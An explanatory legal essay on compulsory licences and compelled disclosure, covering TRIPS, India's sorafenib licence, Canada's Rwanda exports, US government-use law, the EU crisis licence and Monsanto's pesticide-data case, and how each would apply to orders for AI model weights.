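# Compulsory Licensing and Court-Ordered Access to Dual-Use Technology

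## What forced access means and why model weights are a hard case

Forced access is any legal order that makes the owner of a technology let someone else use, copy or inspect it. The best-known kind is the compulsory licence, by which the state lets someone use protected technology without the owner's consent, normally in return for payment to the owner. Public debate about these licences has mostly concerned medicines. A newer question is what an AI developer would have to hand over if a court or regulator ordered it to share its most capable model with a competitor, and whether anyone could carry out the order safely.

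Model weights are the huge set of numbers an AI model uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training sets their values. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reported on openly released models in July 2024, explains that the weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

Many developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access. The model stays on the owner's or a custodian's computers, and customers send requests to it, usually through a programming interface (API). The law review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with the model hub, a site from which developers can often download a model, including its weights, and modify it on their own machines.

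Dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or mass-harm uses. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help a bank's security team or people trying to rob the bank. A trade secret is information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on intellectual property, the information must also have commercial value because it is secret, and people in the relevant trade must not generally know it or have ready access to it.

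### Four things an order can grant

An order can force access to a technology by granting permission to use it. Under TRIPS, a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. A compulsory licence prevents the owner from enforcing that right against a particular user. The Government of Canada's *Compulsory licences under Canada's Access to Medicines Regime* says that the government authorises a third party to use the patented invention without the patent holder's permission. The licensee then has to build the invention with its own staff and equipment, and the owner does not have to hand over anything.

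An order can also require someone to disclose information. Courts routinely do this in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence. In March 2026, for example, a US magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of its models' output to newspapers and authors who were suing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs can learn something about the models from such logs without receiving the models themselves.

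A third possibility is a running service, where the owner keeps the technology but must let others use it on stated terms. Several academic proposals for AI take this form, which does not require the owner to release model weights. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) compares access to AI models with access to electricity, where US utility law requires similar prices for similar customers receiving similar service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a narrower duty that would apply only where evidence shows that a provider has become a gatekeeper. The provider would have to offer equal quality of service on fair and non-discriminatory terms and be open about how it routes requests.

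Finally, an order can require the owner to hand over a copy of the technology. This might be a sample or a machine for older technology, but for AI it is a file containing the weights, plus whatever software the recipient needs to run them.

Real orders can combine these, for instance by adding know-how (the unpatented practical knowledge needed to make a technology work) to a patent licence. They are still worth distinguishing because they end very differently.

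| What the order grants | What the recipient holds | What remains when the order ends |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use an invention | A defence against a patent suit | The factory and the skills, but further use infringes again while the patent lasts |
| Disclosure of information | Knowledge | The knowledge. A court can forbid its use but cannot make anyone forget it |
| A running service | An account | Whatever outputs the user saved |
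| A physical or digital copy | The thing itself | The thing itself, until the recipient returns or destroys it |

A court can count machines and send someone to collect them. Nobody can count the copies of a file with the same confidence.

### How weights differ from a patent

TRIPS requires countries to make patent applicants disclose an invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. In return, the owner gets protection for at least twenty years from filing. The instructions are usually public by the time a government considers a compulsory licence for a granted patent, so the licence changes only whether others may lawfully follow them.

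Nobody publishes instructions of that kind for a closed frontier model. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) gives several reasons why AI firms tend to keep their algorithms, training data and weights secret. Secrecy is easy to maintain and can last longer than a patent, while the patent system may force publication within 18 months. Some AI inventions may also not qualify for patents, and an owner would struggle to detect infringement on a rival's servers. So a competitor could receive a compulsory licence to every patent a frontier developer owns and still be far from having the model.

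Model weights may not contain anything that copyright protects, which would leave nothing to license. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably does not cover them. Copyright needs a human author, and a largely automated training process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes purely functional material, which weights may well be. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, although hardly anyone can read it, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because object code derives from source code that a programmer wrote. If they are right, a copyright licence to a set of weights would permit something that copyright never prohibited. The developer is protected mainly by being the only one who has the file, and by trade secret law, which prohibits taking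 it improperly. To be useful to a rival, an order would have to require the developer to disclose the weights.

Other people may also have rights in the file, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, copying the model also infringes, even when a company only downloads openly released weights to its own server. Courts have not settled the matter. In a case over song lyrics, a Munich court held that Germany's exception for text and data mining does not cover works that become embedded in a model, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that Germany and the UK now take opposite sides on model weights. A judge who ordered a developer to deliver its weights might therefore be ordering an infringement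 against authors who were not party to the case.

Weights are also unusually complete. A patent can leave out much of the know-how that makes a process run well, but a trained model already contains the result of its developer's data and methods, and the recipient can use it without understanding either. The recipient still needs the right software and a lot of hardware. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites an early estimate that a single query to Bing's ChatGPT-based search might need eight specialised processors. But a serious competitor has hardware and could customise the model for far less than the cost of training one, and the same techniques can remove the developer's safeguards, as NTIA notes.

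Copying a model's weights costs next to nothing compared with training the model. Meta used $25 million worth of chips and about $100,000 of electricity to train LLaMA-65B, according to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The model has roughly 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive.

Llama's leak in early March 2023 shows how hard it is to recall model weights. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted the model, but Henderson and Lemley report that the company eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. A court would have more control over a transfer it ordered, because the recipient would be a named company that a judge could order to delete the file and punish for contempt. But the court would still be relying on the recipient's honesty and computer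 security. The order would not bind a thief who copied the weights from the recipient, and the court might never find out about the thief. Ending a patent licence restores the ban on using the invention, and the owner can sue anyone who carries on, but ending permission to use weights does not remove the copy.

Hosted access is easier to withdraw than model weights because the operator can cut off a user. When a political group used OpenAI's technology to build a bot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the developer's account. But providers have to notice misuse before they can stop it, and it is unclear how closely they watch their users. Hosted models can also be copied to some degree. Henderson and Lemley point to research showing that outsiders can imitate or partly reconstruct a model by querying it. Users can sometimes get past a hosted model's safeguards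 with prompts, too.

### The four parts of an access order

Any access order has to settle who qualifies, what the owner delivers, what the recipient pays, and who supervises. The TRIPS rules on compulsory patent licences cover all of this in outline. The would-be user must normally have first tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms, and can transfer the licence only together with the business that uses it. The authorised purpose limits the scope and duration of the use. The owner receives adequate remuneration that takes into account the economic value of the authorisation, and can ask a court or another independent higher authority to review the decision and the amount.

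Who qualifies for access matters much more once secrets are involved. A careless patent licensee mostly harms itself, but a careless holder of model weights could put the owner at risk and, if the model is dangerous enough, everyone else too. Courts already screen people for much smaller disclosures. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (N.D. Cal. 2025), a judge left in place an order that barred the plaintiffs from showing the AI companies' highly confidential material to their chosen expert. The Google search judgment orders access only for rivals certified as "qualified competitors". Sometimes the state itself makes the demands, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* follows into the appeals court.

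The name of a technology seldom makes clear what its owner must deliver. When authors suing OpenAI asked for a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, OpenAI offered only the documents that were at least 20,000 words long, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). An order to share "the model" would leave even more to dispute. It could mean the raw weights from the main training run or the finished version with its safeguards, and it might or might not include later updates and the software that makes the model run efficiently.

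Payment is hard to set because a developer that sells hosted access charges for use, which gives a court few sales of whole copies to compare. Licensing a patented invention also doesn't end the patent, whereas a trade secret can lose its protection altogether if the recipient discloses it. A fair price would presumably have to reflect that risk as well as the value of the use.

Whom the supervisor has to watch depends on whether the recipient gets a copy of the weights or hosted access. If the recipient gets the weights, the supervisor must check how it stores them, which employees can access them, and whether it deletes them when its access ends. If the recipient gets hosted access, the supervisor must watch the owner, who could slow a rival's requests or send them to a weaker version of the model. *The Inference Bottleneck* is largely about that danger. A judge working alone is poorly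 suited to either kind of supervision.

### Whether any court has ordered it

By early December 2026, there were no public reports of an order requiring a developer to give a frontier model's weights to a competitor. A sealed order could exist, but nothing suggests that one does.

Elon Musk came closest to asking for such an order. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board three years later and sued it in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reports that the suit sought an order compelling OpenAI to open all of its research and technology to the public. xAI, the rival company Musk had already launched, would have gained access too. OpenAI's lawyers later told the court that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*.

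A separate federal case, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), which Musk filed that August, did reach trial. By then, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust, and the unwinding of OpenAI's for-profit conversion, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore did not decide whether it could or should order a developer to open a model.

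At least one discovery order has mentioned model weights by name. Disney and its co-plaintiffs are suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator, for copyright infringement. In a reversal of the usual roles, Midjourney sought information about the AI tools that the plaintiffs were developing themselves. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had to produce documents "sufficient to show" their work on consumer image and video generators featuring the disputed works, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". Under that standard, the plaintiffs must produce enough documents to establish what they built or planned to build. The order gives Midjourney evidence for its fair use defence but does not license it to run anyone's model.

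## Compulsory patent licences, from medicines to national emergencies

Patent law has the longest record of forced access. The Paris Convention, an industrial-property treaty first signed in 1883, lets countries pass laws against owners who leave an invention unused, and India's patent law of 1911 provided for compulsory licences. In recent decades governments have used these powers, or threatened to use them, mostly to get cheaper medicines. The results have depended heavily on whether the licensee already knew how to make the product.

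### Article 31 as a procedure

Article 31 of TRIPS governs how countries grant compulsory licences but lets each country choose its own grounds.

A state can normally grant a compulsory licence only after an attempt to obtain a voluntary one has failed within a reasonable time. Under the treaty text in IPPT's *Article 31*, a country may waive this step in a national emergency, in other circumstances of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use, such as a health ministry buying drugs for state hospitals. In an emergency, the government must still notify the patent owner as soon as reasonably practicable. For public use, it must inform the owner promptly once it knows, or has good grounds to know, that a valid patent covers what it is using.

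The authority then judges the application on its individual merits, so a government cannot open every patent in a field at once by decree. The licence must be limited to its purpose. It must also be non-exclusive, so the owner can keep selling the product and licensing other firms. Under an ordinary Article 31 licence, the licensee can export some of its output but must produce predominantly for the domestic market.

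The owner has rights to payment and review, and can also ask for the licence to end once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return. The authority must weigh that request against the legitimate interests of the licensee, who may have built a production line by then.

Two situations have their own rules. If a court or agency has found that the patent owner behaved anti-competitively, a country can skip the negotiation and the domestic-market rule, and it can consider the misconduct when it sets the payment. If an inventor cannot use a new patent without infringing an older one, the newer invention must be an important technical advance of considerable economic significance to qualify for a compulsory licence, and the owner of the older patent is entitled to a licence in return.

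### Semiconductors and national security

Article 31(c) has a special rule for one field, semiconductor technology. A country can grant a compulsory licence in this field only for public non-commercial use or to remedy a practice that a court or agency has found to be anti-competitive. A government therefore cannot license a chip patent to a commercial manufacturer merely because chips are scarce or expensive. The limit would presumably cover the processors that run AI models, though not the models themselves.

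Article 73 covers security more broadly. It lets a country withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets a country take action it considers necessary to protect those interests, if the action relates to fissionable materials or to arms and military supply, or is taken in a time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A government could rely on the article to override a patent or refuse to reveal a technology.

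The words "it considers" leave the government a lot of discretion, but a WTO panel found limits to it in 2020. Qatar had complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect the rights of beIN, a Qatari broadcaster. The panel accepted that the breakdown in relations was an emergency that justified measures keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. It did not accept that the emergency justified Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because prosecution had no plausible connection to the security interests at stake. Some lawyers argued that same year that a pandemic could qualify as an emergency under Article 73, but no government tested the idea in a WTO dispute.

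### India's licence for sorafenib

Sorafenib, which Bayer sells as Nexavar, slows the spread of advanced kidney and liver cancer. India granted Bayer a patent on it in March 2008. In December 2010 Natco, a generic drug manufacturer in Hyderabad, asked Bayer for a licence and proposed to sell the drug for less than 10,000 rupees a month. Bayer was charging 280,428 rupees, according to the Bombay High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014). Bayer refused the request three weeks later, and in July 2011 Natco applied to India's Controller of Patents for a compulsory licence.

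Indian law allows an application for a compulsory licence once a patent is three years old. The applicant must have tried to get a voluntary licence, and the law treats six months as the ordinary limit for those efforts. Bayer argued that Natco had not really tried, because its letter read more like a threat than an offer and Natco never took up Bayer's invitation to write again within 14 days. The judges called that invitation illusory because Bayer had already said no. When they asked Bayer's lawyer in court whether the company would consider a licence now, the answer was still no.

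Natco then needed to establish one of three statutory grounds. The Controller accepted all of them in March 2012.

Whether Bayer was meeting the public's reasonable requirements depended largely on how many patients needed the drug. Natco estimated about 23,000. Bayer's medical director put the number at 8,842, but the company had sold only 593 boxes in 2011, enough for about 200 patients. Bayer wanted to count another 4,686 boxes attributed to Cipla, another Indian manufacturer, which it was suing for infringement. The Bombay High Court said that an adequate supply of a medicine means enough for every patient. It held that an infringer's sales do not count when the patent owner is trying to stop them, and that the total would have been too small even with Cipla's boxes included.

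The second ground was that the drug was not available at a reasonably affordable price. The court said that patent officials must compare the figures the parties put forward, because they have neither the powers nor the staff to investigate prices. It did not calculate a fair price itself. The judges thought Natco's offer of a month's supply for 8,800 rupees was enough to show that Bayer's price was not reasonably affordable.

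Bayer pointed to its patient assistance programme. From April 2012, a patient who qualified could buy three days' tablets and get the other 27 days' supply free. The judges replied that this was charity, given at the discretion of Bayer and the doctor, and not a price open to any member of the public. At Bayer's list price, three days' tablets cost about 28,000 rupees, more than three times what Natco charged for a whole month's supply.

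The last ground was that Bayer had not "worked" the patent in India, since it imported the drug. The Controller read "worked" as "manufactured", but the appeal board and the Bombay court read it less strictly, holding that importing can be enough if the owner shows why it could not manufacture locally. Bayer had factories in India and did not explain why it could not make the drug there.

The licence ran for the rest of the patent's life and covered only sales in India. BioCentury's *Bayer, Natco cancer, generics news* (2014) reports that Natco could charge no more than 8,800 rupees a month, had to make the drug in India, and had to supply it free to at least 600 needy patients a year. The price to patients fell by 97 percent, from about $5,500 a month to $175, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

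The Controller started from a United Nations Development Programme recommendation of 4 percent and set the royalty at 6 percent of Natco's net sales. Bayer appealed. In March 2013 the appeal board upheld the licence and changed only the royalty, raising it to 7 percent, according to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The new royalty came to at most 616 rupees on a month's supply. The Bombay court dismissed Bayer's next challenge in July 2014, and that December the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in a two-sentence order, according to Managing IP's *India’s Supreme Court declines to hear compulsory licence appeal*. The appeals took almost three years, but Natco could keep selling while Bayer litigated because the board had declined to suspend the licence.

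The territorial limit soon led to another dispute. The Delhi High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs Union Of India & Ors* (2019) describes how Bayer asked the courts to make customs officers seize Natco's exports. Natco wanted to send one kilogram of the active ingredient to China for clinical studies, relying on a separate exemption in Indian law that lets people make and sell a patented product solely to generate the information that regulators require. The judge who first heard the case sided with Natco, finding that the exemption covered sales abroad and that the quantity was too small to be commercial.

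### The industry's objection and the campaigners' reply

Bayer's main objection was about who pays for research. *First Compulsory License Order* (Jha, Antani and Gokhale, 2012) reports Bayer's argument that bringing a new medicine to market costs more than €2 billion and that failed projects account for nearly three quarters of research spending. The price of a successful drug has to cover the failures too. A generic manufacturer copies only the successes, and Bayer said that generic firms do not pay to educate doctors or monitor side effects after a drug goes on sale. The company argued that patients would eventually suffer if licences like Natco's became common.

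In response, James Love, a witness for Natco, gave revenue figures indicating that Bayer had recovered its 1994–2004 research spending in a single year. A US tax scheme for drugs that treat rare diseases also covered up to half the research cost of sorafenib. Bayer could have rebutted this with audited accounts, but it objected to producing them, and the judges drew an adverse inference.

Campaigners also questioned how much Bayer had done for Indian patients before it faced a competitor. They said the company set up its access programme only after the licence proceedings began, according to PharmaTimes' *Bayer loses bid to overturn India’s first compulsory licence*.

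The direct loss to Bayer was small. At the list price of about $5,600 a box, its 593 boxes in 2011 were worth roughly $3.3 million, while Natco put worldwide sales in the drug's first three years at $1.2 billion. India was contributing almost nothing to the research budget Bayer was defending. The industry's case therefore depends on what would happen if many countries granted such licences, or if India granted them for many drugs. India has not done so. The Controller rejected an application for the leukaemia drug dasatinib in 2013, because the applicant had not made a credible attempt to negotiate, and turned down another for a diabetes drug in 2016. One licence is not enough to establish whether compulsory licensing discourages invention; that would take evidence from many patents and firms.

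### Making medicines for another country

India could license Natco because India had companies able to make the drug. Many poorer countries have no such company, so they can grant a compulsory licence but nobody at home can use it. The domestic-market rule also prevents a foreign manufacturer from making the drug under a compulsory licence mainly for export.

WTO members took up the problem in the Doha Declaration of November 2001, a political statement on TRIPS and public health. They affirmed that each country may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency, which could include HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They also directed negotiators to find a solution to the export problem. Members agreed on a temporary waiver in 2003, which became a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017 as Article 31bis.

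Under Article 31bis, the importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least developed countries, it must also show that it cannot make the medicine itself. If a patent on the drug is in force there, the importing country has to arrange its own licence. The exporting country then grants a licence for that quantity only. The manufacturer has to mark or package the product distinctively and post the shipment details online before shipping it. The patent owner is paid once, in the exporting country, at a rate that reflects the medicine's value to the importing country.

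Canada passed a law to use the system in 2004. The Canadian generic company Apotex, with encouragement from MSF, developed a tablet combining three HIV drugs. In July 2007 Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs. Apotex failed to get voluntary licences from the patent owners and applied for a compulsory one in September. Canada's patent commissioner granted it about two weeks later. Rwanda held a tender, which Apotex won at just under 20 US cents a tablet. The first shipment left in September 2008 and a second followed a year later.

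No other shipment under the system is known to have reached patients. Apotex said it would not go through the process again unless Canada simplified it. The licence itself took only two weeks, as defenders of the law point out, but by then the company had spent years developing the tablet, getting it approved and looking for a country willing to order it. The licence covered one product, one country and a fixed quantity. A company that needed a larger market to recover its costs would have to start again with every new buyer.

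Many countries also had easier ways to get medicines. India did not grant patents on medicines as products until 2005, so its manufacturers could already export many older HIV drugs without anyone's permission. Patent owners later granted voluntary licences covering dozens of countries. A country can also use the threat of a compulsory licence to negotiate a lower price, which the WTO's records don't show. So the lack of shipments doesn't prove that Article 31bis had no effect, but the article has been a very cumbersome way to get medicine across a border.

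In 2021 Bolivia tried to use the system to import COVID-19 vaccines. It notified the WTO that it wanted 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from Biolyse, a Canadian company. Canada never added the vaccine to the list of products that its compulsory licensing law covers. Even with a licence, Biolyse would have needed to learn how to make the vaccine.

### Government use in the United States

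The United States has no general compulsory licensing law for patents, but under 28 U.S.C. 1498 the federal government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission. A contractor working for the government with its authorisation or consent can do the same.

The owner cannot get an injunction against the use or recover damages from the contractor. It has to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for money claims against the government, where it can recover "reasonable and entire compensation". The government does not have to negotiate first, declare an emergency or make a formal decision to grant a licence. It can authorise the use through a standard clause in a procurement contract.

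Congress gave contractors this protection in 1918, after a Supreme Court decision raised the prospect that patent owners could sue companies building ships for the Navy. Around 1960, military buyers used the power to buy cheaper antibiotics from Italy. It has also been useful as a threat. After letters containing anthrax killed several people in 2001, the US health secretary suggested the government might buy generic versions of ciprofloxacin, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer agreed to cut its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents.

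The statute can shift liability in a patent dispute between companies to the taxpayer. When Arbutus and Genevant sued Moderna over the technology in its COVID-19 vaccine, the US government told the court in February 2023 that claims over doses supplied under a federal contract belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

Section 1498 applies only to use by or for the government, so a competitor cannot rely on it to serve its own customers. It covers copyright as well as patents, but it does not require an owner to hand over anything. A federal agency that wanted to run a private AI model could use the section as a defence against patent and copyright claims, but it would still need to get the weights some other way.

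### COVID-19 vaccines and the missing know-how

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending several parts of TRIPS for the duration of the pandemic. Their proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information (the treaty's term for trade secrets). It applied to treatments and tests as well as vaccines.

The decision WTO members adopted in June 2022 was much narrower. It lets developing countries authorise the use of patents needed to make COVID-19 vaccines, by executive order if they wish, without first negotiating with the owner. They can export any share of the output and take the humanitarian purpose into account when setting the owner's payment. The decision lasts five years and does not require anyone to share trade secrets. Members later failed to agree on extending it to treatments and tests, and no country is known to have used it.

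For the new mRNA vaccines, a lack of manufacturing know-how was a more immediate obstacle than patents. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, although other firms also held patents on parts of the technology. Very few companies, however, could make the vaccine. An mRNA vaccine consists of fragile genetic material inside tiny particles of fat, and the manufacturer has to produce both to a consistent standard at large scale. A patent application seldom includes all the temperatures, suppliers, equipment settings and quality tests that make such a process reliable.

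Sorafenib had been different. It is a small chemical compound, and Cipla was already selling a version before the Controller granted Natco's licence. Neither company needed Bayer's help. The licence worked so quickly because Bayer's patent was Natco's main obstacle.

The World Health Organization set up an mRNA technology centre in South Africa in 2021 to give manufacturers in poorer countries the knowledge they lacked. It asked Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership to share their methods, and they declined. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, went ahead without their help. It chose Moderna's vaccine as a model, partly because of the patent promise and because more information about it was public. Researchers at Stanford University had published the vaccine's genetic sequence after recovering it from leftover drops in used vials. A team at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg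 made the mRNA, scientists elsewhere gave advice, and Afrigen worked out how to put the mRNA into the fat particles. By February 2022, Afrigen had made a laboratory batch.

Afrigen's laboratory batch was impressive, but the company still had to repeat the process at larger volumes, build facilities that met pharmaceutical standards and prepare for clinical trials. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell in the meantime, and the centre turned increasingly to other diseases and to training manufacturers in more than a dozen countries. Its COVID-19 vaccine did not reach the market in time to affect the emergency.

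Drug companies had argued throughout that vaccine supply was limited by shortages of raw materials, export restrictions and a lack of experienced staff, not by patents. The South African project supports part of that argument, since Moderna's promise did not produce a rival vaccine by itself. Campaigners reasonably replied that the companies were describing a shortage of know-how while refusing to share their own. Afrigen spent months rediscovering things that Moderna's engineers could have explained. Even the full waiver that India and South Africa wanted might not have solved this, because it would have allowed countries to stop protecting trade secrets but would not have given governments a way to make companies share their know-how.

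### The European Union's crisis licence

The pandemic also led the EU to create its own compulsory licence. A national licence applies only in the country that grants it, which is a problem when a vaccine's ingredients come from one country and its vials from another. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), in force since 19 January 2026, lets the European Commission grant one licence for the whole Union.

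The Commission can act only after the EU has formally declared one of three types of emergency. Two concern public health and the third concerns serious disruption to the EU's internal market. The Commission publishes a notice, asks an advisory body for an opinion and hears the patent owner, who can agree to a voluntary licence at any point. To grant a compulsory licence, the Commission must conclude that the product is indispensable and that other means could not secure access to it in reasonable time. It can grant one against the advisory body's opinion, but must give reasons.

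The licensee must be able to start production quickly. The licence sets a maximum quantity and expires automatically when the emergency ends. Exports are illegal, which is stricter than the TRIPS rule, although the regulation separately allows EU-wide licences for medicines going to countries with public health problems. To help customs officers spot illegal exports, the licensee must label the products and normally make them look different from the owner's version. It must also keep records and publish the quantities on a website. A large company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €300,000 and daily penalties of up to 1.5 percent of its average daily turnover.

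When setting the payment, the Commission considers the economic value of the licensed activity and any public money that helped develop the invention. The regulation's preamble adds the extent to which the owner has already recovered its research costs. The Indian authorities never managed to get that information from Bayer.

The regulation does not solve the know-how problem. Article 2(3) imposes no obligation to disclose trade secrets, and the preamble extends this to "undisclosed know-how". ECTA (2025), a European association of intellectual property practitioners, noticed that the binding articles do not contain the word "know-how". This omission looks like a weak basis for demanding disclosure, because valuable secret know-how is normally a trade secret and no article gives the Commission power to order its disclosure. A licensee might also cite Article 13, which forbids the owner from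 undermining the licence by its actions or omissions, but the same objections apply. A European manufacturer in Afrigen's position could get permission to use the patents but could not compel the originator to explain the process.

The regulation also excludes defence-related products, as defined by EU or national law. According to the announcement of the 2025 provisional deal, reproduced by Cibeles, it would exclude gas and chips as well. The Commission must reconsider the list of qualifying emergencies by the end of 2027, with particular attention to semiconductors for medical equipment.

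The defence exclusion does not mention dual-use technology. EU law regulates dual-use goods separately from military products, so a civilian product with possible military uses could apparently qualify for a licence if it were indispensable in a declared emergency. The Commission could then authorise a company to make the product. It could not use the regulation to obtain a frontier model's weights, because the regulation covers only patents and closely related rights, does not affect copyright law, and does not require the developer to disclose trade secrets.

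## Compelled disclosure of trade secrets and how it is paid for

A compulsory licence leaves the owner's patent in force, but disclosure can destroy a trade secret. If a government publishes a secret formula, every competitor can use it and the owner cannot sue them. If the government instead gives the formula to a single rival under a duty of confidence, it is still legally a trade secret, but the owner has lost its lead over that rival and now relies on that rival to keep the formula secret.

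### What Article 39 of TRIPS allows

Article 39 requires WTO members to let owners of trade secrets stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using them without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Under a footnote to the article, this phrase covers breach of contract, breach of confidence and persuading someone else to commit either. It also covers third parties who acquire a secret when they knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that such practices were involved.

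Article 39 protects secrets against dishonest conduct, such as breaking a contract or betraying a confidence. A competitor that receives a secret under a court order has done neither, so the article does not seem to prevent a state from ordering disclosure. It also lacks conditions like those in Article 31, such as prior negotiation and adequate payment. An owner could object that if a state routinely gave secrets to competitors, owners would have no real way to protect them. That objection has some force against a general programme of disclosure, but less against a single order.

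The article gives stronger protection to test data that companies must submit to get approval for medicines and farm chemicals containing new chemical entities. If producing the data took considerable effort, the state must protect it against "unfair commercial use". The state must also keep the data confidential unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the state has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. Model weights do not qualify for this extra protection.

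### How US pesticide law makes rivals pay

Before selling a pesticide in the US, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on people and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies by the time its dispute with the EPA reached the Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A second company with a similar product would much rather rely on those studies than repeat them.

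The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use one company's data to support another company's application. Congress first tried this in 1972, but the EPA could not use trade secrets this way without the owner's consent. Manufacturers then persuaded several courts that their health and safety studies could be trade secrets. This blocked much of the scheme, and Congress rewrote it in 1978.

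For a new active ingredient, the company that submitted the data gets ten years of exclusive use, starting when the EPA first registers the pesticide. During that time, the EPA cannot use the data to support a rival's application without the company's written permission. After the ten years, rivals can rely on the data if they offer to pay the company, until fifteen years after the company submitted it. They can then rely on it for free. For example, if a company submitted its studies in 2000 and the EPA registered the product in 2002, the company would have exclusive use until 2012 and a right to payment until 2015. Data that does not qualify for exclusive use is subject only to the fifteen-year payment rule.

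The rival has to send the data owner an offer of payment and give the EPA proof of delivery. If the companies have not agreed on a sum or a way to set one after 90 days, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency, to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is final, and a court can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. The EPA does not delay the rival's registration while the companies argue about money, so the owner cannot block it by dragging out the arbitration.

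The rival does not need to see the studies, because the EPA consults them on its behalf. Under separate rules, members of the public can obtain health and safety data even if it contains trade secrets, but the EPA must normally withhold manufacturing processes. It also cannot give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Anyone who wants to use released data for a US registration must still follow the rules on exclusive use and payment.

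FIFRA does not specify how arbitrators should calculate the payment. Early arbitrators had to devise their own methods, and in 1983 one panel combined a share of the testing costs with a royalty on the rival's sales. *Health and Safety Data*, a law review article on the statute, argues that pursuing several policy goals at once often left the original company with too little protection.

### Why Monsanto could claim money but not secrecy

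Monsanto sued to stop the EPA from using or publishing its studies. It relied on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A district judge agreed, found that the law gave Monsanto's competitors "a free ride", and blocked the EPA from applying the rules. The Supreme Court set aside that judgment.

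The Court first had to decide whether a trade secret is property. The Constitution does not create property rights, so the answer depended on the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters. Missouri treated trade secrets as property. The Court added that an owner can sell a secret or put it in a trust, and that it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The Takings Clause therefore protected Monsanto's studies to the extent that Missouri law recognised them as trade secrets.

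Whether the government had taken that property was harder. Courts usually consider the economic impact of a measure, the character of the government's action, and how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment. Lawyers call these the *Penn Central* factors, after a 1978 case. In *Monsanto* the owner's expectations were decisive, and they depended on when it had submitted each study:

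- Before October 22, 1972, FIFRA did not say whether the EPA could use or disclose the studies. Monsanto could not reasonably expect permanent secrecy in a heavily regulated industry, so there was no taking.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the statute promised not to disclose trade secrets or use them for a rival without consent. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After that, the statute told companies how the EPA might use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted its studies anyway in return for permission to sell, so there was no taking.

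Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. A separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, already prohibited officials from disclosing companies' secrets without legal authority, and O'Connor could not see why a promise in FIFRA itself should create a stronger expectation. It is a good objection, to which the majority answered that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality to the companies submitting data.

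The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its own studies after disclosure, for instance to register products abroad. It reasoned that the property was an advantage over competitors, which disappears once they can use the data too. But if a published study revealed that a pesticide was harmful and sales fell, the owner could not claim compensation for the lost sales.

Monsanto also argued that Congress was taking its property for the private benefit of other companies. The Court accepted that rivals would benefit most directly, but said that avoiding duplicate research and making it easier to enter the market were legitimate public purposes.

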